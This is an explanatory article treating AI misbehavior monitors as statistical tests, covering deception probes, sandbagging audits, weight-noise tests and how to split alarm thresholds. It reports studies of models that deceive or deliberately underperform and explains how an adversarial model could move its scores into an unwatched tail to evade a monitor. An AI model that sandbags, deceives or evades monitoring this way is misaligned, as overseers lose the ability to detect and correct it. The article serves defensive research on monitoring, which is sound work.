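# Detecting misaligned behavior when the direction of deviation is unknown or adversarial

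## Monitoring as a statistical test

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society at large intend. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a similar definition from the International AI Safety Report of 2026. Goals are hard to observe, so in practice people look at conduct. Misaligned behavior is conduct that serves such goals, such as lying to a user, hiding an ability from testers or quietly sabotaging a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction to the field from the think tank CSIS, also includes blackmail and notes that many of the most worrying cases come from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model a goal and then an opportunity or a reason to misbehave.

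People can't read everything a widely used model writes, so developers use automatic monitors. A monitor computes a number, the score, from a model's outputs or from its activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes on the way to its next word), and uses a fixed rule to decide whether to raise an alarm. An output monitor might be a second language model that rates how suspicious each transcript is from 0 to 100. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for monitoring activations instead, which is that a capable model may learn to write text that looks innocent, including its written-out reasoning. Both kinds of monitor usually raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which makes sense only if misbehavior raises the score.

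Such a rule is a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the behavior is ordinary, so the score follows its usual distribution. The alternative is that the model is misbehaving. Raising an alarm means rejecting the null hypothesis. *STATS 300A Lecture 12* (Mackey, Park and Fong, 2015), the notes of a Stanford statistics course, illustrates the idea with a patient's first symptom. In its made-up figures, fever is the first symptom in 1% of colds and 10% of flus. A doctor who diagnoses flu whenever fever comes first will misdiagnose 1% of colds and detect 10% of flus. The 1% is the false-positive rate, written α, which is the share of ordinary cases that raise an alarm. The 10% is the power, which is the share of misbehaving cases (here, flus) that raise one. Fainting is the first symptom in 1% of colds but only 2% of flus, so a doctor who went by fainting would have the same false-positive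 rate but a power of 2%.

Each illness in this example has a single known table of symptom frequencies. Mackey and colleagues call a hypothesis simple if it contains one distribution and composite if it contains more. Ordinary behavior comes fairly close to a simple null hypothesis, because an operator can record as much of it as they like. Misbehavior is nearly always a composite alternative, because a lie and an act of sabotage may move the score differently, and there is no table for kinds of misbehavior that have not happened yet.

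To choose a threshold, operators compute scores for calibration data, which are ordinary cases set aside for the purpose. With 10,000 ordinary conversations and a target false-positive rate of 1%, they set the threshold so that 100 scores lie above it. Because the calculation uses no misbehaving cases, operators control only the false-positive rate, and only as long as future ordinary traffic resembles the calibration data. The test's power depends on how the misbehaving cases score.

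Even a 1% false positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms a day if the monitor checks a million conversations daily. If 100 of those conversations involved misbehavior and the monitor caught 95 of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

### The normal-shift model

Most of the arithmetic needs only one simple model. Scores from ordinary behavior follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Misbehavior shifts the mean to θ, which is measured in standard deviations and can be positive or negative, and leaves the spread unchanged. An operator can put any roughly bell-shaped score into this form by subtracting the mean of the ordinary scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The model is a simplification, since real scores can have heavier tails and misbehavior may change the spread as well as the mean.

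For α = 1%, the threshold is 2.33. A misbehaving case raises an alarm with probability 1 − Φ(2.33 − θ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Power depends on the threshold. For a summary that does not, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots power against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a random misbehaving case scores higher than a random ordinary one. In the normal-shift model, the misbehaving score minus the ordinary score has mean θ and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(θ/√2).

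| Shift θ | AUROC | Power at α = 1%, alarm on high scores |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 | 0.0008% |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.04% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

At this 1% false-positive rate, the power is only 37% despite a high AUROC of 0.92. For negative shifts, the power falls below the 1% that an operator would get by ignoring the score and flagging a random 1% of cases.

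### What an AUROC of 0.2 means

Suppose nine transcripts are numbered by score, from 1 for the lowest to 9 for the highest. Transcripts 1, 2, 5 and 6 contain misbehavior, and the other five are ordinary. This gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one transcript with misbehavior and one ordinary transcript. The transcript with misbehavior has the higher score in four of these pairs, because 5 and 6 each score above 3 and 4. The AUROC is therefore 4/20, or 0.2.

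Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores have an AUROC of 0.2. An investigator who has time to read three transcripts and starts with the highest scores might find only innocent ones, while a colleague who starts with the lowest might find misbehavior in the first two. Multiplying every score by −1 raises the AUROC to 0.8, so in that sense 0.2 is as informative as 0.8, and 0.5 is uninformative. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AUROC of 0 as complete inversion, meaning that the score separates the two groups perfectly but puts every pair in the wrong order.

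The harm comes from using the score without reversing it. In the normal-shift model, an AUROC of 0.2 corresponds to θ = −1.19. An operator who raises an alarm on the highest 1% of ordinary scores would catch about one misbehaving case in 4,600. Random alarms at the same rate would catch one in 100, and alarms on the lowest 1% would catch about one in eight. To choose the lowest 1%, the operator only needs to know the sign of θ. But learning the sign takes labeled examples of the misbehavior, and the operator has none for a new kind.

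An AUROC reliably below 0.5 is a reversal, but a low AUROC from a small sample can be due to chance. With only nine transcripts, a score that ranked them at random would have an AUROC of 0.2 or lower about one time in ten.

### A probe for deception

Monitors that work on activations need a direction to measure along, as a linear probe illustrates. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations h, which contains several hundred to many thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant to get the score w·h + b. The score depends only on how far h lies along the direction w, so changes in h at right angles to w do not affect it.

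Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, built such a probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). One of their two training sets follows an idea from *Representation Engineering* (2023). In that paper, Zou, Phan and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supplied a factual sentence as its reply.

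Natarajan and colleagues, who rebuilt the probe, describe how it is trained. The researchers insert each factual sentence as the model's reply, once after the honest prompt and once after the deceptive one, so the wording of the reply is the same both times. They record the activation h at every token of the reply except the last five. Then they fit a logistic regression, choosing w and b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 after the deceptive prompt and close to 0 after the honest one.

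Leaving out the last five tokens cuts the sentence off before it is clear whether the statement is true. "The blue whale is the" could continue with "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot rely on the statement's truth and has to rely on the effect of the prompt. To score a new reply, Natarajan and colleagues average over its tokens, again leaving out the last five.

The labels determine which end of w is the deceptive end. If the researchers had coded honest as 1 and deceptive as 0, the regression would have returned −w and −b, with the same boundary and accuracy but every score reversed. The role of the labels is easier to see in the method from *Representation Engineering*. It first uses principal component analysis to find the axis along which the paired activations differ most, which has no preferred end. It then uses the labels to choose the axis's direction.

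The labels record which prompt preceded each sentence, and the training data contains no actual deception. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the contrast captures an intent to deceive, since in their experiments the wording of the prompts mattered far more than the choice of facts. Even so, anyone who reads a high score as a sign of deception assumes that a model with its own reasons to deceive will move along w the same way as a model that has just been told in one line to play a deceptive person.

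That assumption held up well in Apollo's tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The settings included a trading bot that conceals its use of insider tips, a chatbot playing a dishonest car salesman, and an agent that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With its threshold set to flag 1% of chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

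These two results are not quite consistent under the normal-shift model. An AUROC of 0.96 means a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations, which would give a power of 56% at α = 1%. A power of 95% takes a shift of about 4. Part of the gap probably arises because the two results use different ordinary cases. The AUROC compares deceptive answers with honest ones in the evaluation data, whereas the 1% false-alarm rate is for everyday chat, which is presumably easier to distinguish from deception. If so, the same threshold could raise many more false alarms on honest answers in tense situations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that the probe sometimes fires because deception is the topic, and they judged its performance too weak for a robust defense. Other teams have since found that such probes score some lies as less deceptive than honest answers, and later sections discuss how far the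 original results carry over.

### Three kinds of ignorance about the shift

The designer of a monitor may know which quantity misbehavior changes but not whether misbehavior raises or lowers it. For example, a score might measure how much reasoning a model writes before it acts. A model that is sabotaging its task might write more because it has more to plan, or it might write less to conceal the sabotage. In this case, only the sign of the shift θ is unknown. The shift is either +δ or −δ, where δ is the separation, the smallest shift that the designer assumes misbehavior causes. Mackey and colleagues derive the most powerful test for each sign, and whether the test rejects for high or low values depends only on that sign. An operator can also set alarms for both high and low values, though this reduces power somewhat.

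With activations, the direction of the shift may be unknown. An ordinary case is now a vector with many coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and misbehavior adds a vector of length δ in some direction. A probe along w measures only the part of the shift that lies along w, which is δ times the cosine of the angle between the shift and w. For δ = 4 and α = 1%, a probe that points in exactly the right direction has 95% power. At an angle of 60 degrees, the score shifts by only 2 and the power falls to 37%. At 120 degrees, the shift is −2, so misbehaving cases tend to score lower than ordinary ones, and an alarm on low scores would fix this. At 90 degrees, an alarm on low scores doesn't help either, because misbehaving and ordinary cases have the same score distribution.

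So far θ has been unknown to the designer but not chosen by an opponent, so past cases can be used to estimate how likely each value is. Suppose that nine past cases in ten moved the score up by 3 standard deviations and the tenth moved it down by 3. An operator who watches for high scores at α = 1% catches three quarters of the upward cases and almost none of the downward ones, or 67% overall, which may be acceptable. An opponent who knows the rule will choose −3 every time, and the detection rate falls to about five in a hundred million. That opponent could be a person who prompts or retrains the model to get past the monitor, or the model itself, if it has worked out how the monitor operates.

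Odds from past cases don't protect against an opponent who can respond to them, so the operator needs to know the test's worst-case power over the whole composite alternative. That power always depends on δ, the smallest shift in the score that harmful behavior is assumed to cause. If the opponent can misbehave without shifting the score (θ = 0), no rule based on the score has power above α against that behavior, so any better guarantee requires that assumption.

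## When a monitor may assume the direction

An operator who knows whether misbehavior raises or lowers a score should look for deviations only in that direction, and doesn't need to know how far the score moves. Both points follow from a 1933 result by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson.

### One threshold for every size of shift

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies when the null hypothesis and the alternative each contain a single distribution. Here, ordinary cases have density f₀(x) at score x, and misbehaving cases have density f₁(x). The most powerful rule with a false-positive rate of at most α raises an alarm wherever the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) exceeds a constant c. The operator picks c so that the false-positive rate is exactly α.

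α is the limit on the false positive rate. Raising an alarm at score x adds f₀(x) to that rate and f₁(x) to power, so the monitor should choose the scores with the highest ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) first and add more until the false positive rate reaches α. In the earlier example of colds and flus, fever adds ten points of power for each point of false positives, while fainting adds only two.

To prove this, let A(x) be 1 where the likelihood-ratio rule raises an alarm and 0 elsewhere, and let B(x) be the probability that another rule raises one. A − B cannot be negative where f₁ is greater than c·f₀, because A is 1 there, and cannot be positive where f₁ is smaller, because A is 0 there. The product (A − B)(f₁ − c·f₀) is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral over all scores. That integral equals the difference in power between the two rules, minus c times the difference in their false-positive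 rates. Since the other rule's false-positive rate is no higher than α, its power cannot exceed that of the likelihood-ratio rule. A rule with the same false-positive rate can match its power only by making the same decision at every score where f₁ and c·f₀ differ.

In the normal-shift model, the likelihood ratio for a shift of θ is e^(θx − θ²/2). If θ is positive, the ratio rises with the score x, so testing whether the ratio exceeds c is equivalent to testing whether the score exceeds some threshold. That threshold depends only on the false-positive rate. For α = 1%, it is 2.33 whether θ is 0.5 or 4. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful, because no other test with the same false-positive rate has more power against any positive shift.

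Knowing that misbehavior raises the average score isn't quite enough, because the result requires the ratio to rise steadily with the score, and it may not if misbehavior also changes the spread. Suppose misbehavior raises the mean from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2. The logarithm of the ratio is then (3x² + 2x − 1)/8 minus a constant, which is lowest at x = −1/3 and rises on both sides, so a score of −3 is as strong a sign of misbehavior as a score of 2.33.

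### No test is best against both signs

If the shift could be either +δ or −δ, no uniformly most powerful test exists. Against +δ, the most powerful test raises an alarm for scores above 2.33. Against −δ, the likelihood ratio is e^(−δx − δ²/2), which falls as x rises, so the most powerful test raises an alarm for scores below −2.33. In each case the ratio equals c at only one score, so any equally powerful test must have the same alarm region, apart from that point. A test that was most powerful against both shifts would therefore have to raise alarms only above 2.33 and also only below −2.33, which is impossible.

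Statisticians respond with a weaker requirement, called unbiasedness. A test is unbiased if its power against every alternative is at least its false-positive rate, α, so that misbehavior never makes an alarm less likely than ordinary behavior does. A one-sided test fails this requirement when the alternatives include shifts in the other direction, because its power against those shifts is below α, as the earlier table showed.

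The best unbiased test is the symmetric two-sided test, which at α = 1% raises an alarm for scores above 2.58 or below −2.58. An unbiased test has power of exactly α at θ = 0 and at least α on both sides, so its power curve is flat at zero. In the normal-shift model, this means that the ordinary cases that raise alarms have an average score of zero, so high and low alarms must balance. Under this condition, the most powerful test against a given θ raises an alarm where e^(θx) exceeds some straight line a + bx. The exponential curve bends upward, so it lies above the line in two tails, which must be symmetric to balance. The cutoffs are the same for every θ, so this test is the most powerful unbiased test against shifts of any size and either sign.

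Unbiasedness is a strict requirement, and an operator may not want to meet it fully. A rule with a false-positive rate of 0.9% from high scores and 0.1% from low ones is biased, but only against reversed shifts smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. Any two-sided rule loses some power against shifts in the expected direction, and the next section shows how much.

### The argument over one-sided tests in medicine

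Medical researchers disagree about the same choice when they compare a new treatment with an old one. Liang, Preacher and colleagues (2025), in *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test*, defend one-sided tests on the ground that most hypotheses have a direction. They cite reviews of more than 2,700 published hypotheses, over 90% of which were directional. If researchers have good reason to expect an improvement, a two-sided test puts half of its rejection region on the side that nobody predicted. In the paper's worked example, an estimated effect 1.78 standard errors above zero is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.038) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.075).

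In *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*, Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016) argue that a two-sided test at 5% works in practice as a one-sided test at 2.5%, because doctors won't adopt a new treatment whether it proves worse than the existing one, even at p = 0.0001, or exactly equal to it. They rework the design of a trial in osteosarcoma, a rare bone cancer, and find that a one-sided test at 5% reduces the number of patients needed from 820 to 646. By their reasoning, however, this reduction comes from doubling the chance of adopting a treatment that is no better than the existing one, from 2.5% to 5%.

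Some investigators believe that one-sided tests should never be used, according to *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors*, an introduction to the subject. One objection, raised in *The Search for Significance*, a study of p-values in psychology journals, is that nobody can verify whether researchers chose a one-sided test before they saw the data or switched to it because the two-sided test had failed. Liang and colleagues agree that researchers must choose the test before they see the data, and recommend registering the choice publicly.

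Operators of monitors are less likely to choose the direction after seeing the data, because they set the threshold before the traffic arrives. But a developer does so if they test a probe on labeled examples, find an AUROC of 0.3, reverse the score and report 0.7. The reversed probe needs to be tested on new examples before anyone should believe the 0.7.

Under the usual criterion, which Martin Bland and Douglas Altman stated in the *BMJ* in 1994, researchers may use a one-sided test if a large difference in the untested direction would lead them to the same action as no difference. *A randomized, controlled, prospective trial to evaluate the haemostatic effect of Lyostypt* (Baumann, Schumacher and colleagues, 2009) applied this criterion when comparing Lyostypt, a new material for stopping bleeding from the stitches in an artery, with Surgicel, the standard one. Surgeons would continue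 to use Surgicel whether Lyostypt proved much slower or equally fast, so the trial tested only whether Lyostypt was faster.

*Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research* instead allows a one-sided test if the treatment can do no harm, as with iron supplements for patients whose hemoglobin is low. Researchers must know what can happen to apply that criterion, but the same-action criterion only requires them to know what they would do. This makes it easier to apply to an AI system whose possible misbehavior nobody can list. The same-action criterion is also stricter than Liang and colleagues' argument from directional hypotheses, since a confident prediction doesn't satisfy it if a result in the opposite direction would change what people do.

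For a monitor, "no difference" corresponds to an ordinary score, after which the operator usually lets the system continue. The operator may watch only high scores if they would also let the system continue after an extremely low one.

### A toxicity filter and a deception probe

A toxicity filter, which scores text for insults, threats and similar abuse, meets the criterion. Its direction comes from the definition of the score, which is meant to measure what the operator wants to block. An extremely low score means unusually mild text, which the operator would let through.

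A one-sided alarm can still miss abuse. A user who disguises an insult with odd spellings may lower its score into the ordinary range, but an alarm on extremely low scores wouldn't catch the insult either. The case for a one-sided alarm would weaken if the operator reused the filter to look for misalignment in general. A model that suddenly became very nice to its users might be flattering them for an ulterior motive, so someone should probably read the conversation.

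A deception probe gets its direction from training labels, so a high score means that the activations resemble those of a model told to play a dishonest person. An extremely low score means that the reply looks more "honest" than almost anything in ordinary chat. The model may be very honest, or it may be deceiving in a way that moves the activations against the labeled direction. Missing a deception is much worse than reading a transcript unnecessarily, so someone should read the transcript. Because an extremely low score should lead to a different action from an ordinary one, the probe fails the criterion for assuming the direction.

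*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In its experiment, a red team built language models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests, and a blue team tried to identify which ones. One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team's deception probes generally gave Cedar higher scores when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, as expected. In tic-tac-toe, however, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. This reversal is between samples from a single sandbagging model, so it is weaker evidence than a reversal against honest models would be.

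The blue team checked the direction by telling each model to underperform and looking at whether its deception scores rose as its accuracy fell. The scores did not rise for Oak, the other sandbagging model, so the team rightly disregarded the probes on it. The check is easy to run, but it only covers cases where the model is told to underperform, and a model that underperforms without being told to may produce different activations.

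A low score can also come from a bad baseline. The blue team compared each model's scores on tests with its scores in ordinary chat. If a model's activations already look deceptive during chat, its test scores will seem low by comparison, and an adversarial model might exploit this. An operator who finds an unusually low score therefore has reason to check both the transcript and the supposedly ordinary cases used for the baseline.

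### Adding noise to find hidden ability

Sandbagging is hard to detect from the outside because a weak model and a strong model that hides its ability can give the same wrong answers. In *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The direction in which accuracy should move follows from an assumption about how sandbagging works. A sandbagging model has to suppress an ability it has, which Tice and colleagues suggested makes its behavior more complex and less stable. A little noise might then break the suppression before it damages the ability, so accuracy would rise, whereas the accuracy of an honest model should fall because it has no suppression to break.

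The measure is an improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. In the original experiments, noise sometimes raised the accuracy of sandbagging models but tended to lower that of honest ones.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports results from a version of the test run on Cedar and Oak after the game had ended. The ratio averaged 1.094 (± 0.116) on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 (± 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normal, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66. Noise usually helped a little in both cases, so the paper concludes that the test could not distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary failure to elicit a model's best performance. Earlier, models that had only been instructed to underperform had shown ratios of around 2.

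Some of the gap between 1.094 and 1.038 may be an artifact of the ratio. Taking the best of several uncertain measurements pushes the ratio above 1 by chance. The effect is larger when the starting accuracy is lower, so sandbagging increases it. Suppose ten noise levels leave the true accuracy unchanged and each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best of the ten will be about 4.6 points too high on average, which gives a ratio of 1.08 for a model with 60% accuracy and 1.15 for one with 30%.

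The assumption that noise does not improve honest models has also become less secure. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random noise to the weights of ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often a noisy copy beat the original on a task. The share of better copies grew steadily with model size. Most of these copies improved on some tasks and got worse on others, and part of the improvement came from formatting answers correctly. A test that takes the best accuracy over many noisy copies would probably raise more false alarms on large honest models than on small ones.

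Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, dispute the explanation for these gains. They matched or exceeded the gains on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the model's output scores, without changing the weights. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. The cause hardly matters for the sandbagging test, because the improvement ratio relies on selecting the best of many variants, which can make even an honest model look better.

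The newest results also weaken the assumption about sandbagging models. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models to underperform on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons) and ARC (school science). They then added noise whose strength they had tuned on separate MMLU questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy over five trials, in percentage points.

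| Model told to underperform | MMLU | WMDP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +29.2 | +18.7 | +57.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +24.2 | +10.2 | +23.8 |
| Mistral-24B | +8.8 | +8.3 | +29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.4 | −6.4 | +5.8 |

The causal explanation holds for three of the models but fails for GPT-OSS-20B on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, accuracy fell by less than the reported spread between trials (8.2 points on MMLU and 6.9 on WMDP), so the results don't show that noise reliably lowers this model's accuracy. But an operator waiting for a clear rise in accuracy would have missed the sandbagging.

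The test did worse on models trained to sandbag, because noise failed to bring out abilities the models had. Niyigaba and colleagues used two Mistral models that answered properly only after a password. With noise, both got about 16% of answers right. When the researchers instead wrote the opening words of the reply, a technique called prefilling, the models got 57% and 50%. Two other Mistral models had learned to sandbag through circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen inputs. They scored almost 0% with noise, compared with 61% and 25% with prefilling.

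A related experiment suggests that the direction of the difference can depend on whether noise is added to a model's activations or its weights. EleutherAI expected that weight noise might change the behavior of scheming models more than that of others, and tested this on POSER, a benchmark that includes deliberately misaligned models. Strong activation noise changed the misaligned models more than the aligned ones. Weight noise changed the misaligned models slightly less on average, but the size of the change separated the two groups poorly, whether larger or smaller changes were taken to indicate misalignment.

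A model whose accuracy collapses under a little noise may still be hiding ability. The circuit-broken models scored zero while hiding real ability, but an operator following the original account, on which honest models collapse, would clear them. The noise test therefore fails the same-action criterion too. After a collapse, the operator should try another way of drawing out the ability. The operator should do the same when the score doesn't change, because GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on MMLU barely moved while it was sandbagging.

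In the auditing game, the most successful follow-up was to fine-tune each model on a single correct solution to the task. This raised Cedar's accuracy above the level it reached with the password, and after the game the researchers found that it also raised Oak's by about 35 points on the one test where Oak sandbagged. But it raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on another test, which kept the blue team wrongly suspicious of it. Fine-tuning also does not always work. On Niyigaba and colleagues' password-locked models, it recovered much less performance than prefilling did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that removing underperformance may be more practical than detecting it. An operator who fine-tunes every model this way does not have to decide which direction of change is suspicious.

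## What it costs to watch both tails

To watch both tails at the same false-positive rate, a monitor must move its original cutoff outward, so it catches fewer of the cases that shift in the expected direction. This loss is modest in the normal-shift model.

### Power and sample size

Let z(q) be the score that a share q of ordinary cases exceeds, so that z(1%) = 2.33 and z(0.5%) = 2.58. Against a shift of θ, the one-sided test has power Φ(θ − z(α)). The two-sided test puts half of α in each tail and has power Φ(θ − z(α/2)) + Φ(−θ − z(α/2)). The last term is the probability of an alarm in the tail opposite the shift, and at α = 1% it is tiny for any shift above 1. Liang and colleagues drop this term, which leaves a constant difference of z(α/2) − z(α) inside Φ and lets them convert the power of one test into the power of the other. At α = 1%, watching a second tail therefore reduces power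 as much as shrinking every shift by 0.25 standard deviations.

An operator can make up for the lost power with more data. If a monitor averages n independent scores from the same model, the standard deviation of the average is smaller by a factor of √n, so a shift of θ standard deviations in each score moves the average by θ√n of its own standard deviations. For 80% power, θ√n has to equal z(α) + 0.84 in a one-sided test and z(α/2) + 0.84 in a two-sided one, because Φ(0.84) is 80%. The ratio of the two required sample sizes is the square of the ratio of these sums, whatever the value of θ.

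| False-positive rate α | Shift needed, one-sided | Shift needed, two-sided | Extra data for two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.49 | 2.80 | 27% |
| 1% | 3.17 | 3.42 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 3.93 | 4.13 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 4.56 | 4.73 | 8% |

If misbehavior moves each score by half a standard deviation, a one-sided test at α = 1% needs 41 scores and a two-sided test needs 47.

The relative penalty for watching both tails shrinks as α gets smaller, because the normal curve drops more steeply farther out. Near a cutoff z, halving the tail area requires moving the cutoff outward by somewhat less than 0.69/z, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The cutoff moves by 0.32 at α = 5% but by only 0.20 at 0.1%. The total shift needed also grows from 2.49 to 3.93, so the move is a smaller fraction of the total.

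Working monitors cover much of this range. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. A linear probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier, and the whole system refuses 0.05% of queries. If nearly all traffic is harmless, these percentages approximate false-positive rates, and watching a second tail would require 28% more data at the 5.5% rate and 9% more at the 0.05% rate.

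### How common reversals have to be

At α = 1%, with misbehavior that moves the score by 3 standard deviations, the one-sided test again has a power of 0.75 in the expected direction and almost none in the other, while the two-sided test has 0.66 in both. If a share r of misbehaving cases moves the score in the other direction, the one-sided test catches about 0.75 × (1 − r) of misbehaving cases. The two-sided test therefore detects more on average when r is above about 11%.

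The break-even share depends heavily on the size of the shift:

| Shift, in either direction | One-sided power, expected direction | Two-sided power | Break-even share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 6% | 38% |
| 2 | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| 3 | 75% | 66% | 11% |
| 4 | 95% | 92% | 3% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.4% |

When the shift is large, the slightly stricter cutoff loses almost no power, so even rare reversals justify a second tail. A second tail is harder to justify when the shift is small, because the one-sided test already has little power. Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, argues for wider use of preregistered one-sided tests and notes that the gain in power depends on having the direction right. The last column shows how often the direction can be wrong before a two-sided test becomes the better choice.

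Few operators could estimate that share to within a few percentage points, and a sound theory of the mechanism doesn't guarantee that it is low. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* (Puri, 2025) gives an example from cancer treatment. More radiation should cause more side effects, but doctors often give lower doses to frail patients, who are at higher risk anyway, so a naive analysis can associate lower doses with more harm. A monitor that counts the sensitive files an agent opens could go wrong in the same way if the operator gives the least trusted agents the fewest permissions.

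The direction can also change from one model to the next. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes a two-sided monitor for harmful prompts, built using only 200 harmless ones. It finds the axis along which the activations of harmless prompts vary most, measures the angle between that axis and a new prompt's activations, and scores how unusual the angle is in either direction. Harmful prompts had angles about 2.4 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts in three versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and about 2.4 below it in three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. An operator who set a one-sided alarm on one family and reused it on the other would be watching the wrong tail. Two small model families from one developer are too few to show how often this happens, but they make a reversal rate of 1% or 2% look optimistic.

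### Dividing the false positives unequally

The two tails don't need equal shares of the false-positive rate. If the operator allows 0.9% false positives in the expected tail and 0.1% in the other, the cutoffs are 2.37 and −3.09. Against a shift of 3, power is about 0.74 in the expected direction and 0.46 in the other. Compared with the one-sided test, this split loses just over one percentage point of power in the expected direction and gains 46 in the other. On average, it detects more shifts than the one-sided test if more than about 3% of them are in the unexpected direction, and more than the even split if fewer than about 27% are.

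Lakens (2016) recommends such splits to researchers who want to know about an effect in either direction but care more about one. He takes up Rice and Gaines's 1994 proposal to put 4% in one tail and 1% in the other. By the sample-size formula above, that split needs about 9% more data than a one-sided test at 5% to reach 80% power in the preferred direction. An even split needs 27% more than the one-sided test.

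A prior belief about reversals determines the best split. Suppose a share r of misbehaving cases shifts by −θ and the rest by +θ, and the monitor raises an alarm above u or below −l. At the best split, one more false positive must buy the same number of expected detections in either tail. That number is proportional to (1 − r)e^(θu) at the upper cutoff and to r·e^(θl) at the lower one, leaving out two small terms that cancel. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

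l − u = ln((1 − r)/r) / θ.

For r = 10% and θ = 3, the lower cutoff should be 0.73 farther from zero than the upper one. At α = 1%, this gives almost exactly 0.9% to the upper tail and 0.1% to the lower tail.

The same formula works when missing a reversed case does k times as much damage as missing an ordinary one. The operator replaces r in the fraction's denominator with k·r. Missing a reversed case might well do more damage, for instance because no other monitor is likely to catch it. With r = 10% and k = 9, the two directions have equal weight, so the best split is equal tails. The table gives the best splits for a shift of 3 at α = 1%, where the weight of reversals is their share of the total expected damage.

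| Weight of reversals | False positives, expected tail / other tail | Power, expected direction | Power, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.994% / 0.006% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.90% / 0.10% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.75% / 0.25% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50% / 0.50% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Even an operator who gives reversals a weight of only 1% should keep a small alarm in the other tail. It would account for about one in 175 false positives and catch nearly a fifth of the reversed cases.

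These figures assume that every shift has the same size. *Smaller p-values via indirect information* (Hoff, 2019) covers beliefs spread over many sizes. If the operator's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the test with the highest average power raises an alarm when |x + μ/τ²| exceeds a constant. For example, a belief centered on 2 with a standard deviation of 2 gives a 16% chance of a negative shift. At α = 1%, the cutoffs are then 2.34 and −3.34, with false-positive rates of 0.96% in the upper tail and 0.04% in the lower. With μ = 0 the test is the usual symmetric one, and as μ/τ² grows it approaches the one-sided test. The false-positive rate stays at α however wrong the belief is, but a wrong belief can greatly reduce power.

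Operators have to weigh the possible errors for their own case, because conventional values of the significance level α come from a different problem. Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, treat a test as a choice between declaring an effect positive, declaring it negative and making no declaration. In their symmetric version, α/2 is the loss from making no declaration divided by the loss from declaring the wrong sign, so α = 5% means that a wrong sign is 40 times as bad as no declaration. If a monitor's high and low alarms both send a transcript to a reviewer, getting the sign wrong does little harm, and failing to raise an alarm can be the worse mistake.

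### Tight clusters and skewed scores

The loss of nine percentage points in the main example assumes that misbehaving scores are as spread out as ordinary ones. In the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llorente-Saguer found that the angles of harmful prompts had an eighth of the ordinary spread and were centered 2.39 standard deviations above the ordinary mean. If both sets of angles were normally distributed, a one-sided test at α = 1% would catch 69% of the harmful prompts and a two-sided test would catch 7%, because the cutoff would move from just below the center of the harmful cluster to above most of it. At α = 5%, the two-sided test would catch nearly all of them.

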